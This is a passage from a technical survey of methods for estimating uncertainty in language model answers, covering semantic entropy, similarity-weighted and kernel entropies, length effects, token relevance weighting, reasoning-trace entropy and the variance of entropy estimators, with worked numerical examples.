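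Wording can still affect tests that score the text of an answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) notes that two equivalent phrasings can get different scores, and isolates the problem by training models on the same knowledge in different words. Competition among wrong answers can also make a model look better than it is. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) made small changes to the training data, replacing one consistent wrong rule per type of task with two. Accuracy at ranking a right answer above a wrong one rose from 47% to 79%, but the overall division of probability between the right and wrong systems hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The wrong answers had split their share of the probability, and the paper withdraws its earlier interpretation of the increase in accuracy.

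### Computing semantic entropy

Semantic entropy deals with split probability by adding it back together. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several complete answers to the question. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough.
2. Attach the question to each answer and pass pairs of answers to a classifier for natural language inference, which labels one text as entailing another, contradicting it or neither. Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other.
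3. Go through the answers in order. Compare each one with a single member of every existing class, and either add it to a class that matches or start a new one.
4. Add up the probabilities of the distinct answers in each class, then rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
5. Take the entropy of the totals.

Step 2 must include the question because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris", and vice versa.

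Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Suppose ten samples contain "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" four times and "London" once. Adding the probability of every copy counts common answers twice, through both their probability and their frequency. London's share falls from 0.10 to 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.11 nats. Discrete semantic entropy avoids this by ignoring the probabilities and using each meaning's share of the samples, here 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London.

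The estimator that Kuhn and colleagues print for step 5, which they call unbiased, averages −log p over the classes with equal weight. For the Paris example it gives 1.20 nats instead of 0.33, because London counts as much as Paris. Later papers weight each class by its probability, as in the list above. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) presents the method as a way to detect confabulations, the paper's term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

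### Problems with hard grouping

Semantic entropy depends on the accuracy of the classifier that tests whether two answers are equivalent. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found the classifier 92.7% accurate on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, where the answers come from a supplied passage. This may not be high enough. If ten differently worded answers all mean the same thing, and the classifier misses 7.3% of true matches, independently each time, the chance that all ten end up in one class is only about a half. A single misplaced answer raises the discrete semantic entropy from 0 to 0.33 nats, the same value as when one answer in ten really does differ in meaning.

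Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question, so some disputed cases aren't classifier errors. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a web summary that shares its title with the *Nature* paper, describes a case where the method failed. The summary is by OATML, the Oxford research group where Kuhn and colleagues developed semantic entropy. Some answers to a question gave a specific date and others gave only the year. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate classes and the model looked uncertain. The answers are interchangeable if the question asked for the year, but not if it asked for the day.

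*Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) argues that two-way entailment creates too many classes when one answer merely adds information, and accepts the stronger of the two directions instead. That fixes the date example, but it can make the entropy depend on the order of the answers, because two answers can each match a third without matching each other. For example, suppose a model gives three equally frequent answers about the first Moon landing, "1969", "20 July 1969" and "16 July 1969". Each date entails the year, but the dates contradict each other. If "1969" comes first in step 3, both dates join its class and the entropy is 0. If a date comes first, the other date starts its own class, the year joins one of the two, and the entropy is 0.64 nats. Two-way entailment gives three classes and 1.10 nats in any order.

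Comparing an answer with only one member of each class assumes that if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c. This holds for true equivalence but may not hold for a classifier's judgements. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, criticise this kind of grouping because it is sensitive to sampling order and to noisy judgements. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) removes the dependence on order by putting all answers linked through a chain of matches into one class. In the Moon example with one-way entailment, this always puts both dates in the same class as the year, so two contradictory answers count as agreement.

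### Graded similarity

Another response is to give up on classes and let two answers be partly alike. Cheng and Vlachos (2024), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation with Similarity-Sensitive Entropy*, borrow a formula that ecologists devised to measure biodiversity when some species resemble each other:

H_S = −Σᵢ p(i) log Σⱼ p(j) S(i, j),

where S(i, j) is the similarity of answers i and j, from 0 to 1, and each answer has similarity 1 to itself. The inner sum is the expected similarity between answer i and a random answer from the model. An answer that resembles most of what the model might say contributes little, even if its exact wording is rare.

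If S is 0 for every pair of different strings, the inner sum is p(i), and the formula gives sequence entropy, the highest value it can take. If S is 1 within a meaning class and 0 between classes, it gives semantic entropy. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) proves a similar result for its own measure, which adds up similarities between sampled answers and becomes discrete semantic entropy when any two answers count as either fully similar or not similar at all.

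Kernel language entropy takes a different route. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, in *Kernel Language Entropy*, arrange the similarities in a matrix K with a row and a column for each answer, scaled so that the diagonal adds up to 1. The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, which means that none of its eigenvalues is negative. The eigenvalues λ then add up to 1 like probabilities, and the score is their entropy:

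KLE = −Σ λ log λ.

Physicists call this the von Neumann entropy and use it for mixtures of quantum states. If all the answers are identical, K has one eigenvalue of 1 and the score is 0. If n equally weighted answers have nothing in common, K has n equal eigenvalues and the score is log n.

Nikitin and colleagues build K by treating the answers as points in a network and using the inference classifier's probabilities to set the strength W of each link. One choice for K is the heat kernel, e^(−tL), rescaled to meet the condition on the diagonal. Here L = D − W, and D is the diagonal matrix of each point's total link strength. The kernel describes how heat placed on one answer would spread to the others in time t. If t is too large, the heat evens out, all the answers look alike, and the entropy falls to zero. They prove that for any grouping some kernel reproduces semantic entropy exactly,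 so kernel language entropy can capture every distinction that semantic entropy can, as well as some that it can't.

An example in *Shapley Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference. Asked who wrote the "Queen of the Night" aria, a model answers "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart" with probability 0.5, "Mozart" with 0.4, and a wrong name with 0.1. The wrong name is either Beethoven, another composer, with similarity 0.5 to Mozart, or Leonardo da Vinci, with similarity 0. With Beethoven, the inner sum in the ecologists' formula is 0.95 for each Mozart answer and 0.55 for Beethoven, so the entropy is −0.9 × ln 0.95 − 0.1 × ln 0.55 = 0.11 nats. To compute kernel language entropy for the same answers, a simple kernel multiplies each similarity by the square root of the product of the two answers' probabilities. Its nonzero eigenvalues are 0.927 and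 0.073, which give 0.26 nats.

| Measure | Wrong name is Beethoven | Wrong name is da Vinci |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence entropy | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Similarity-sensitive entropy | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Kernel language entropy, simple kernel | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Shapley uncertainty | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The last row is the measure Zhu and colleagues propose. It treats the answers as correlated Gaussian variables and divides their joint entropy among them using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a total. Shapley shares always add up to the total, so their unweighted sum equals the joint entropy. The measure can differ from the joint entropy only if it also uses the answers' probabilities, as the worked example does.

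Li and Du still group answers, but let each answer belong partly to several groups. They also replace the von Neumann entropy with a Rényi entropy, whose order sets how much rare meanings count. For eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, the Rényi entropy of order 2 is 0.20 nats, while the von Neumann entropy is 0.33 nats.

If a model puts 0.9 on "Mozart" and 0.1 on another answer, "Mozart" has a 10% chance of being wrong by the model's own probabilities, whether the other answer is "Beethoven" or "da Vinci". Graded measures assign less uncertainty to the Beethoven case because they also account for how far off the alternative would be. That makes sense in translation, where a near miss is still useful, but a near miss on a date or a drug dose is just wrong.

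### Factual equivalence

Graded measures also inherit errors from the method used to score similarity. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that these errors cause most of the problems. They separate each method into an operator, which compares two answers, and an aggregator, which combines all the comparisons into one number. Most research has focused on aggregators and has taken operators from existing models built for other purposes.

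They tested the usual operators on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. A general sentence encoder, which maps each text to a vector, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the key fact, such as Paris and Madrid. The language model's own internal representations gave 0.87 to contradictory pairs with the same ending. Inference classifiers made the opposite error, scoring correct answers as too dissimilar when their wording differed. They gave 0.29 to pairs in which one answer was much wordier, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence naming Paris as the French capital, and 0.27 to a full sentence paired with the bare name. These results are consistent with the 92.7% accuracy that Kuhn and colleagues measured, since the answers in these pairs differ in length far more than typical trivia answers do.

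If a model is evenly split between Paris and Madrid, and the encoder gives the two answers a similarity of 0.91, similarity-sensitive entropy is 0.05 nats when it should be 0.69. Cheng and Vlachos also found high similarities in translation, often above 0.8 between random samples, and they raise every similarity to a power tuned on held-out data. The 20th power turns 0.91 into 0.15 and increases the entropy to 0.55 nats. But it also turns a paraphrase's similarity of 0.95 into 0.36, and no power can correct the ranking if the encoder scores a contradiction above a paraphrase.

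Hoche and colleagues instead trained an encoder to compare answers. They sampled answers to NQ-Open questions from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and had a second model mark each one right or wrong. Each training example contained two right answers and one wrong answer to the same question. Training pushed the similarity between the two right answers to at least 0.2 above that between a right answer and the wrong one. The encoder reads each answer together with the question. It processes each answer once instead of once per pair, which cut the comparison time from over 1.1 seconds per question to about 0.03.

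They then swapped this encoder into existing measures without changing the formulas. The tests covered 18 combinations of six models and six datasets, half of them text-only and half with images. They did not include the NQ-Open dataset or the Llama-3.1-8B model. The AUROC improved in 120 of 126 comparisons.

| Measure | Mean AUROC as published | With the new encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
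| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel language entropy, heat kernel | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Entropy of cosine-similarity eigenvalues | 0.679 | 0.759 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.640 | 0.678 |

For mean token entropy, the encoder gives more weight to the tokens that carry the answer. Even without these weights, mean token entropy scored 0.640 from a single greedy answer, while semantic entropy scored 0.610 from 20 samples. So measuring meaning with a poor equivalence operator can work worse than not measuring it at all. The choice of formula matters less than the choice of operator. Switching from semantic entropy to kernel language entropy raised the score by 0.067 with the old operators and 0.030 with the new one, whereas changing the operator raised semantic entropy's score by 0.116.

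Much of the improvement came from the wrong answers in the training examples. When Hoche and colleagues trained on pairs of right answers alone, the eigenvalue measure scored 0.650, below the 0.679 of the untrained encoder. Adding answers to unrelated questions as contrasting examples raised the score to 0.705, and using wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759. Hiding the question from the encoder lowered the score by only 0.017, although the score fell in all 18 combinations.

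The encoder was trained on matching pairs of right answers but never on matching pairs of wrong ones, so it might have learned to pull right answers together and scatter wrong ones. That would raise AUROC without making the encoder better at recognizing equivalent answers. Hoche and colleagues reply that the encoder never receives correctness as an input, and that it gives a similarity of 0.980 to two wordings of the false claim that Madrid is the capital of France. A test on many repeated errors would be much more convincing than this single pair.

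## The effect of answer length

A better test of equivalence does not remove the effect of answer length. Many uncertainty scores start from the negative log-probability of a whole answer. Each token adds a term that is never negative, so longer answers tend to score higher. At an average of 0.3 nats per token, a ten-token answer scores 3 nats and a hundred-token answer scores 30 nats, the latter corresponding to a probability of about 10⁻¹³.

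An answer's probability falls as the answer gets longer, even when the model is very confident. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.99, a hundred-token answer has a probability of only 0.37. Malinin and Gales attribute this effect to an assumption that tokens are conditionally independent, but the product formula makes no such assumption. The probability falls because each added token multiplies it by a number below 1.

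### Why long answers are all improbable

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) explains the underlying result with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 20 tosses, the most likely sequence is all heads, but its probability is only 0.0008. Any particular sequence with 14 heads is about 160 times less likely, but there are 38,760 such sequences, and their combined probability is 0.19. Sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads account for 53% of the total probability.

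Each toss has an entropy of 0.61 nats, so 20 tosses have 12.2 nats. A sequence with 14 heads has a negative log-probability equal to this total. In information theory, the "typical set" contains the sequences whose negative log-probability is close to the total entropy. Long random sequences almost always fall in this set.

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that as a sampled text gets longer, its negative log-probability per token approaches the average token entropy along that text. This version of the law of large numbers holds even though tokens, unlike coin tosses, are not independent, and the entropy at each token depends on everything written so far.

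The proof uses the gap, at each position, between the sampled token's negative log-probability and the token entropy. The expected gap given the earlier tokens is zero, as in the derivation of the chain rule. The gaps therefore tend to cancel over a long text, even though later tokens depend on earlier ones. The proof also requires every token that the model can sample to have at least some minimum probability, such as 10⁻¹⁰.

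Mudireddy and colleagues checked this on text from GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, sampling each token from the 100 most likely. The negative log-probability per token stayed within two standard deviations of the average token entropy throughout. The result applies only to text that a model samples itself. For a *Harper's Magazine* article, Llama's negative log-probability per token was several standard deviations above the average token entropy. For an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, it was several standard deviations below, and the average token entropy was only 0.11 bits, because the model had memorised the book.

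"Close" here means close per token. Suppose a model chooses at every step between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. After 100 tokens, the token entropies add up to 32.5 nats, and the negative log-probability of a sampled answer has a standard deviation of 6.6 nats around that total. After 10,000 tokens, the total is 3,251 nats and the standard deviation is 66. The typical gap is then ten times larger in total but ten times smaller per token. The result doesn't cover greedy decoding, which in this example gives a 100-token answer with a negative log-probability of 10.5 nats, about a third of the summed entropy.

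So the negative log-probability of a long sampled answer depends mostly on its length and on how uncertain the model was at a typical token. But one long answer may not be enough to estimate sequence entropy. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a list at 0.1 nats per token or a story at 1 nat per token. At 100 tokens, the negative log-probability is about 10 nats for a list and 100 for a story, while the sequence entropy is about 56 nats, which is far from both.

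Length may also magnify a model's errors. Ahmed and Singh use a 2020 bound on the difference between a model's average surprisal on real text and the entropy of the text it generates. For a fixed error per token, the bound grows faster than the length of the text, so a model that predicts each next token well could still have badly miscalibrated entropy over long answers. The bound is an upper limit, though, and real models may not reach it.

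### Dividing by length

Malinin and Gales used length normalisation, which divides by the number of tokens, to compare answers of different lengths. OATML's *Nature* paper on semantic entropy notes that this assumes an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. The paper still normalises because doing so had worked in tests, but acknowledges that there is "little theoretical justification" for it.

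One drawback is that the normalised scores no longer behave like probabilities. Suppose a model has a million equally likely answers, each twenty tokens long. Each answer has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and its normalised score is the twentieth root of that, about 0.50. The scores therefore add up to about half a million rather than 1. This is partly why OATML's method has to rescale the totals for its meaning classes.

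A more serious problem is that averaging entropy over a longer answer dilutes the uncertainty. Suppose a model is evenly split between two facts and certain of everything else. If the answer is one token long (ignoring the stop token), its mean token entropy is 0.69 nats. If the model puts the same fact in a twenty-token sentence, the mean falls to 0.035 nats, although the answer is just as likely to be wrong. A one-token answer with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.20 nats, so an answer with a 5% chance of error gets a much higher mean than the twenty-token sentence, which has a 50% chance.

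Adding up the token entropies instead gives 0.69 nats for both versions of the evenly split answer. But the sum also counts choices of wording that don't change the answer. If the fact is certain but two words are each an even choice between synonyms, the sentence scores 1.39 nats, twice as much as the sentence whose fact is evenly split. The mean has the same problem, at 0.069 nats per token for the first sentence and 0.035 for the second.

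Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how scores vary with answer length. They took 2,000 examples from each of several translation, summarisation and mathematics datasets and fitted a straight line to each score as a function of length. For Llama 3.1 8B translating German into English, the slope on their normalised scale was 0.45 for the raw negative log-probability, −0.11 for mean token entropy, and −0.08 for perplexity, which also averages over tokens. So dividing by length overcorrects and makes long translations look slightly too certain. A likely reason is that longer sentences contain more tokens that merely finish a word or a set phrase.

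### Subtracting the trend

Vashurin and colleagues propose to subtract the fitted line instead of dividing. If u is the uncertainty score and L is the number of tokens, the corrected score is

u − (αL + β),

where α and β come from a regression on other answers to the same kind of task. Suppose α is 0.3 nats and β is 1 nat. The line predicts 4 nats for a ten-token answer and 31 nats for a hundred-token one. If their actual scores are 6 and 28 nats, the corrected scores are 2 and −3, so the short answer is the more uncertain for its length.

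Subtracting the trend between length and uncertainty is only right if length is unrelated to quality. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, longer solutions were more often wrong, so part of the trend is informative. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and subtract that too. An answer whose length is typical of wrong answers then keeps a higher uncertainty score. This version needs some answers graded for quality, and quality and uncertainty must be on comparable scales.

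They use the simpler version for translation, arguing that translation quality is mostly unrelated to length. Their figures are less clear-cut, since 45 of the 72 slopes they list for translation quality are statistically significant, but those slopes are small, at most 0.18 in either direction.

They measured the gains with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 if withholding the most uncertain answers works no better than withholding answers at random, and 1 if the uncertainty score ranks all answers perfectly by quality. When translation quality was measured with COMET, a learned metric, the correction raised the ratio by an average of 0.09 for the raw negative log-probability and 0.08 for mean token entropy. In the best case, Russian to English with Llama, the ratio for the top-scoring method rose from 0.45 to 0.59. On GSM8K, the ratio again rose by 0.08 for mean token entropy but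 did not rise for the raw negative log-probability, probably because that score's growth with length already helped flag wrong solutions. Gains on summaries were 0.03 or less.

The length correction can't fix dilution, because it subtracts the same amount from every answer of a given length. The ranking of two twenty-token sentences therefore stays the same, whether the uncertain token is a date or a synonym.

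### Weighting tokens by relevance

Fixing dilution requires some way to tell which tokens carry the answer. The main methods replace the plain average with a weighted one:

score = Σ w(t) × (−log p(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)),

where the weights w(t) add up to 1. Ordinary length normalisation gives each of L tokens a weight of 1/L.

In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) weight each token by how much deleting it changes the meaning. They remove one token at a time and use a sentence-similarity model to compare the question and answer with and without it. The token's relevance is 1 minus that similarity, and its weight is its relevance divided by the total for the answer. When a model answers a question about the ratio of mass to volume with "density of an object", deleting "density" changes the meaning far more than deleting "of", so "density" gets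 more weight. They named the weighted score TokenSAR.

Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, compromise between relevance and length, with weights of

w(t) = 1/(2L) + u(t)/2,

where u(t) is the token's importance and the importances add up to 1. Their example is the answer "Mars is the Red Planet" to the question of which planet has that name, where only "Mars" answers the question. To find the importances, they hide one phrase at a time and ask a model trained to mark answers whether the result still matches the original. The more a phrase matters, the lower the match. A softmax with a temperature of 0.01 then turns the differences into importances, which in practice gives nearly everything to the phrase that matters most. Bakman and colleagues trained a small network of 110 million parameters to do all this in one pass.

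Here is how the scores treat the twenty-token sentence with one evenly split fact, if the fact's token has 80% of the relevance or importance:

| Score | Weight on the fact's token | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens | 1 | 0.69 |
| Length-normalised | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| MARS | 0.425 | 0.29 |
| TokenSAR | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Dilution can also happen inside a name. Once a model has written "Shake", the token "speare" is almost certain, so it adds almost no entropy. Bakman and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B by assigning all of each phrase's importance to one of its tokens. The AUROC was 0.751 when they chose the most uncertain token and 0.699 when they chose the least uncertain one. Sharing the importance equally among the phrase's tokens also gave 0.751.

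Across five models and three question-answering datasets, MARS raised the AUROC of the length-normalised score of a single answer by 0.028 on average and 0.058 at most. It raised the AUROC of length-normalised entropy by as much as 0.062, but that of semantic entropy, which already removes much of the noise from wording, by no more than 0.015. On 415 medical questions, where answers often ran to several sentences, the AUROC of the single-answer score rose only from 0.624 to 0.629. This small gain is discouraging because dilution should be worst in long explanations.

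Averaged over four models and two datasets, TokenSAR had an AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.644 for length-normalised entropy and 0.675 for entropy without normalisation. Relevance weighting therefore mostly made up for the loss from dividing by length. Duan and colleagues got a larger improvement, to 0.727, from a different step that gives credit to answers resembling the other samples. Adding the token weights to that step lowered the average slightly, to 0.724.

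TokenSAR's advantage disappears on longer outputs. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Confidence-Aware Uncertainty Quantification in Natural Language Generation*, tested it on answers that included step-by-step reasoning, using Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen3 models. TokenSAR and length-normalised entropy both averaged 0.734, and they were within 0.001 of each other in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. TokenSAR's weights must have been nearly uniform in effect, perhaps because deleting one token from a long chain of reasoning hardly changes its overall similarity. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) instead selects tokens by working backwards from the answer through the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each earlier token contributed to predicting the next one.

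### Long answers with many facts

A biography or a summary has no single fact that an uncertainty score could weight most heavily. Some of its claims may be right and others wrong, so one score for the whole text is of limited use even if it is accurate.

The OATML researchers dealt with this by scoring claims separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. GPT-4 then split the biographies into 150 factual claims, and the researchers found that 45 were false.

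Having the model rewrite each sentence several times and computing the semantic entropy of the versions failed because the new sentences were often about something else. One version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. Such versions differ in meaning only because the model could have mentioned its facts in many orders, and it may be sure of every fact.

Their solution was to turn each claim back into a question:

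1. A model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
2. GPT-4 answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
3. For each question, the method computes discrete semantic entropy over the three new answers and the original claim.
4. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

The entropy ranges from 0, when all four answers to a question agree, to 1.39 nats, when all four differ. If more than half of the answers are refusals such as "not available", the method assigns the maximum. The test for equivalence is looser than usual because it accepts entailment in one direction as long as neither answer contradicts the other.

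This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also had a higher AUROC than a stronger baseline, in which GPT-4 saw the alternative answers before judging the claim. However, that baseline was slightly more accurate once both methods had rejected more than a fifth of the claims. The weakest step was writing the questions, which sometimes didn't address the main point of the claim. The method also takes a lot of computation because it generates 18 new answers for each claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims.

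LUQ (2024), a later method for long text, compares complete sampled texts with one another, so it needs no invented questions. In Lin and colleagues' tests on reasoning problems, LUQ had an average AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.734 for length-normalised entropy. For the methods that group answers by meaning, Lin and colleagues compared only the final answers, because grouping whole chains of reasoning was too inaccurate.

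Lin and colleagues found that length-normalised entropy did better on news summaries than methods based on meaning. They think this is because those methods group whole texts, ignoring that the separate facts in them are independent. But length-normalised entropy had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.55, barely better than guessing, and they scored the summaries by word overlap with a reference, which is a poor test of factual accuracy.

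### Token entropy in reasoning traces

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before their final answer. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, a 50/50 choice between two tokens that determines the answer adds only 0.0007 nats to the mean token entropy. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have therefore studied where in the trace the entropy occurs.

The entropy in a reasoning trace is concentrated in a minority of its tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examined a million tokens of reasoning and found that 80% had an entropy below 0.672, which in nats is just under that of a fair coin toss. It calls the remaining 20% "forking tokens" because they often lead the reasoning down different branches. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total. According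 to *HTPO* (2026), the lowest-entropy tokens mostly complete words or sentences. High-entropy tokens tend to be transition words, so the mean token entropy of a trace roughly measures how often the model might change direction.

Probably only a minority of these forks are real choices. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separately identified the tokens that plan the next stage of a solution. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the rest reflected different ways to phrase a step or carry out a calculation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where the likely next tokens are "company" and "company's". The paper tests whether a fork is real by substituting the alternative token, letting the model continue,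 and checking whether the outcome changes. This is more reliable than entropy alone, but requires generating many continuations.

Entropy along a trace carries some information about whether the final answer is right. In *ERR+* (2026), the running average of token entropy fell sharply in correct traces after an initial period of exploration, and stayed high in incorrect ones. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) used the shape of the entropy curve, along with other measures, to predict correctness in five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with an AUROC of up to 0.807. However, this paper associates a steeper and straighter slope with wrong answers, which is hard to reconcile with *ERR+* if the slopes are downward in both.

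The first 300 tokens alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.801. A model has often not reached its answer by then, so the signal may largely reflect how hard the question is. That would still help in deciding which answers to check, but much less in choosing between several answers to the same question.

Token probabilities near the end of a trace can be especially misleading. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For confidence based on token probabilities, the error rose from 0.186 at the start of the reasoning to 0.312 at the eighth step. One reason may be that by then the model is mostly reporting what it has already worked out. Suppose half of a model's traces for a problem reach 12 and half reach 15, and in each trace the model then assigns probability 1 to the answer it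 reached. The token entropy at the final answer is 0 in every trace, but the entropy over final answers is 0.69 nats. By the chain rule, those 0.69 nats must come from earlier tokens, where they are mixed with entropy from the choice of wording.

The same paper avoids this problem by measuring uncertainty about the final answer directly. After each reasoning step, it has the model complete the solution five times and computes the entropy of the five answers. The shape of the entropy curve across steps helped predict correctness, but the total fall in entropy had almost no correlation with it (−0.06). The five answers can converge whether or not the answer they converge on is right.

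## Sampling theory and simulations of entropy estimates

Five completions are a small sample, and so are the ten answers per question that studies of semantic entropy typically use. An estimate from so few answers varies by chance from one set to the next. It may also be biased, meaning that its average over many sets differs from the true value. Drawing more answers reduces the chance variation, but halving its typical size takes four times as many.

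### Two estimates of sequence entropy

Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can estimate sequence entropy from sampled answers in two unbiased ways. The plain estimate averages the answers' negative log-probabilities. The chain-rule estimate averages their sums of exact token entropies. The chain-rule estimate is often safer, but not always, as it replaces the negative log-probability of one random token at each position with the exact average over all tokens.

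Suppose a model produces the strings "a", "b0" and "b1" with probability 1/3 each. The sequence entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Each string's negative log-probability is also 1.585 bits, so the plain estimate is exact after a single sample. The first token has an entropy of 0.918 bits, since "a" has probability 1/3 and "b" has 2/3. The remaining entropy is 0 bits after "a" and 1 bit after "b", so the chain-rule estimate from a single sample is either 0.918 or 1.918 bits. Its mean is correct, but its variance is 2/9.

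The chain-rule estimate is instead the more accurate one when a model makes a single choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. It gives the exact entropy, 0.469 bits, while the plain estimate gives 0.15 bits nine times out of ten and 3.32 bits the rest of the time.

| Model | Sequence entropy (bits) | Standard deviation of one plain sample | Standard deviation of one chain-rule sample |
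|---|---|---|---|
| Three equally likely strings | 1.585 | 0 | 0.47 |
| One choice, 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Bridge example | 1.75 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

An answer's negative log-probability equals its summed token entropies plus the gaps between each token's surprise and the entropy at that position. The gaps average zero, so they usually just add noise to the plain estimate. In the three-string model, however, they cancel the variation in the summed entropies. Drawing "b" is 0.333 bits less surprising than average and drawing "a" is 0.667 bits more surprising, which exactly offsets the extra bit of entropy that follows "b". The plain estimate benefits in this way when likely tokens lead to uncertain continuations. If unlikely tokens lead to them instead, the chain-rule estimate does better.

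One can also mix the two estimates by adding a fraction of the summed gaps to the chain-rule estimate. The mixture is still unbiased, and with the best fraction its standard deviation is never higher than that of either estimate alone. Statisticians call the added term a control variate. In the bridge example, the best fraction is 0.16, which lowers the standard deviation only from 0.26 to 0.23 bits, and in practice one would have to estimate the fraction from a pilot sample.

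Both estimates are imprecise when a model's answers are of very different kinds. For the model that is equally likely to write a list or a story, each sample gives an estimate of either about 10 or about 100 nats, so the average of ten samples still has a standard error of around 14 nats.

### A variance guarantee that does not hold

Amini and colleagues state a theorem that conflicts with this kind of example. They estimate the KL divergence between two models by sampling strings from one of them. The plain estimate averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for each string, while the chain-rule estimate adds up the exact divergence at each position. According to the theorem, the chain-rule estimate never has higher variance than the plain one.

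A small change to the three-string model gives a counterexample. The first model is uniform over "a", "b0" and "b1", and the second is uniform over those three and "b2". Each string from the first model is 4/3 as likely under the first model as under the second, so the plain estimate always equals the true value, 0.415 bits. The chain-rule estimate is 0.025 bits when the sampled string is "a" and 0.610 bits when it starts with "b".

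The proof is wrong because it treats the positions of one string as if they came from independent strings. Replacing a random term with its average does lower the variance at any single position, but the variance of a sum also depends on how its terms vary together. Ahmed and Singh make the same claim for entropy itself, but the original three-string model is a counterexample. They appeal to the law of total variance, which would apply if the chain-rule sum were the expected value of the plain estimate given all the token distributions along the path. It isn't, because those distributions give some information about which tokens were sampled. In the three-string model, a 50/50 choice at the second position means that the first token was "b".

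The chain-rule estimate may still be the better default. Amini and colleagues tested it on a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews, measuring the divergence from the same model before that tuning. They drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. With one sample per estimate, the standard deviation was 0.11 for the chain-rule estimate and 0.16 for the plain one, around a mean of 6.76. The chain-rule estimate therefore needed about half as many samples for the same precision. It also takes little extra computation. Ahmed and Singh found that two to four sampled continuations were enough for a stable entropy estimate, though their continuations were only a few tokens long.

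### Samples with and without probabilities

Estimating entropy can take far fewer samples when the probabilities of the sampled answers are known. Suppose one model is uniform over a million answers and another over a billion, so their entropies are 13.8 and 20.7 nats. If an observer can see the probabilities, one answer from each model is enough to tell them apart. Otherwise, the observer can only check which answers repeat. A hundred samples from the first model are all different 99.5% of the time, and a hundred from the second almost always are, so the two models look practically the same.

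This contrast holds in general. If there are n possible answers, the standard deviation of a sampled answer's negative log-probability is at most ln n (for n of at least 3). Reducing the standard error of the entropy estimate to ε therefore takes at most (ln n / ε)² samples. For the 10⁵¹ strings of ten tokens, ln n is about 118, so roughly 14,000 samples are enough to reduce the standard error to 1 nat for any model. Clément Canonne and Ronitt Rubinfeld proved in 2014 that the number of samples needed in this setting grows no faster than the square of ln n.

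Samples from a uniform distribution over n strings only start to repeat after about √n draws, which for ten-token strings is more than 10²⁵. In the worst case, a good entropy estimate from samples alone needs even more draws. Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant proved in 2011 that the number needed grows in proportion to n / log n, almost as fast as n.

Commercial interfaces don't always return probabilities. GPT-4 did not return them when OATML ran its experiments, so the *Nature* paper introduced discrete semantic entropy. By the time the paper came out, GPT-4 did return them. An interface that gives only the probability of each token the model wrote is enough for the plain estimate, but the chain-rule estimate requires the whole distribution. Suppose an interface lists the 20 most likely tokens, which together have probability 0.98, out of a vocabulary of 128,000. The missing 0.02 adds between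 0.08 and 0.31 nats to the token entropy, depending on how it is spread. For a 100-token answer with the same gap at each token, the possible totals span more than 20 nats.

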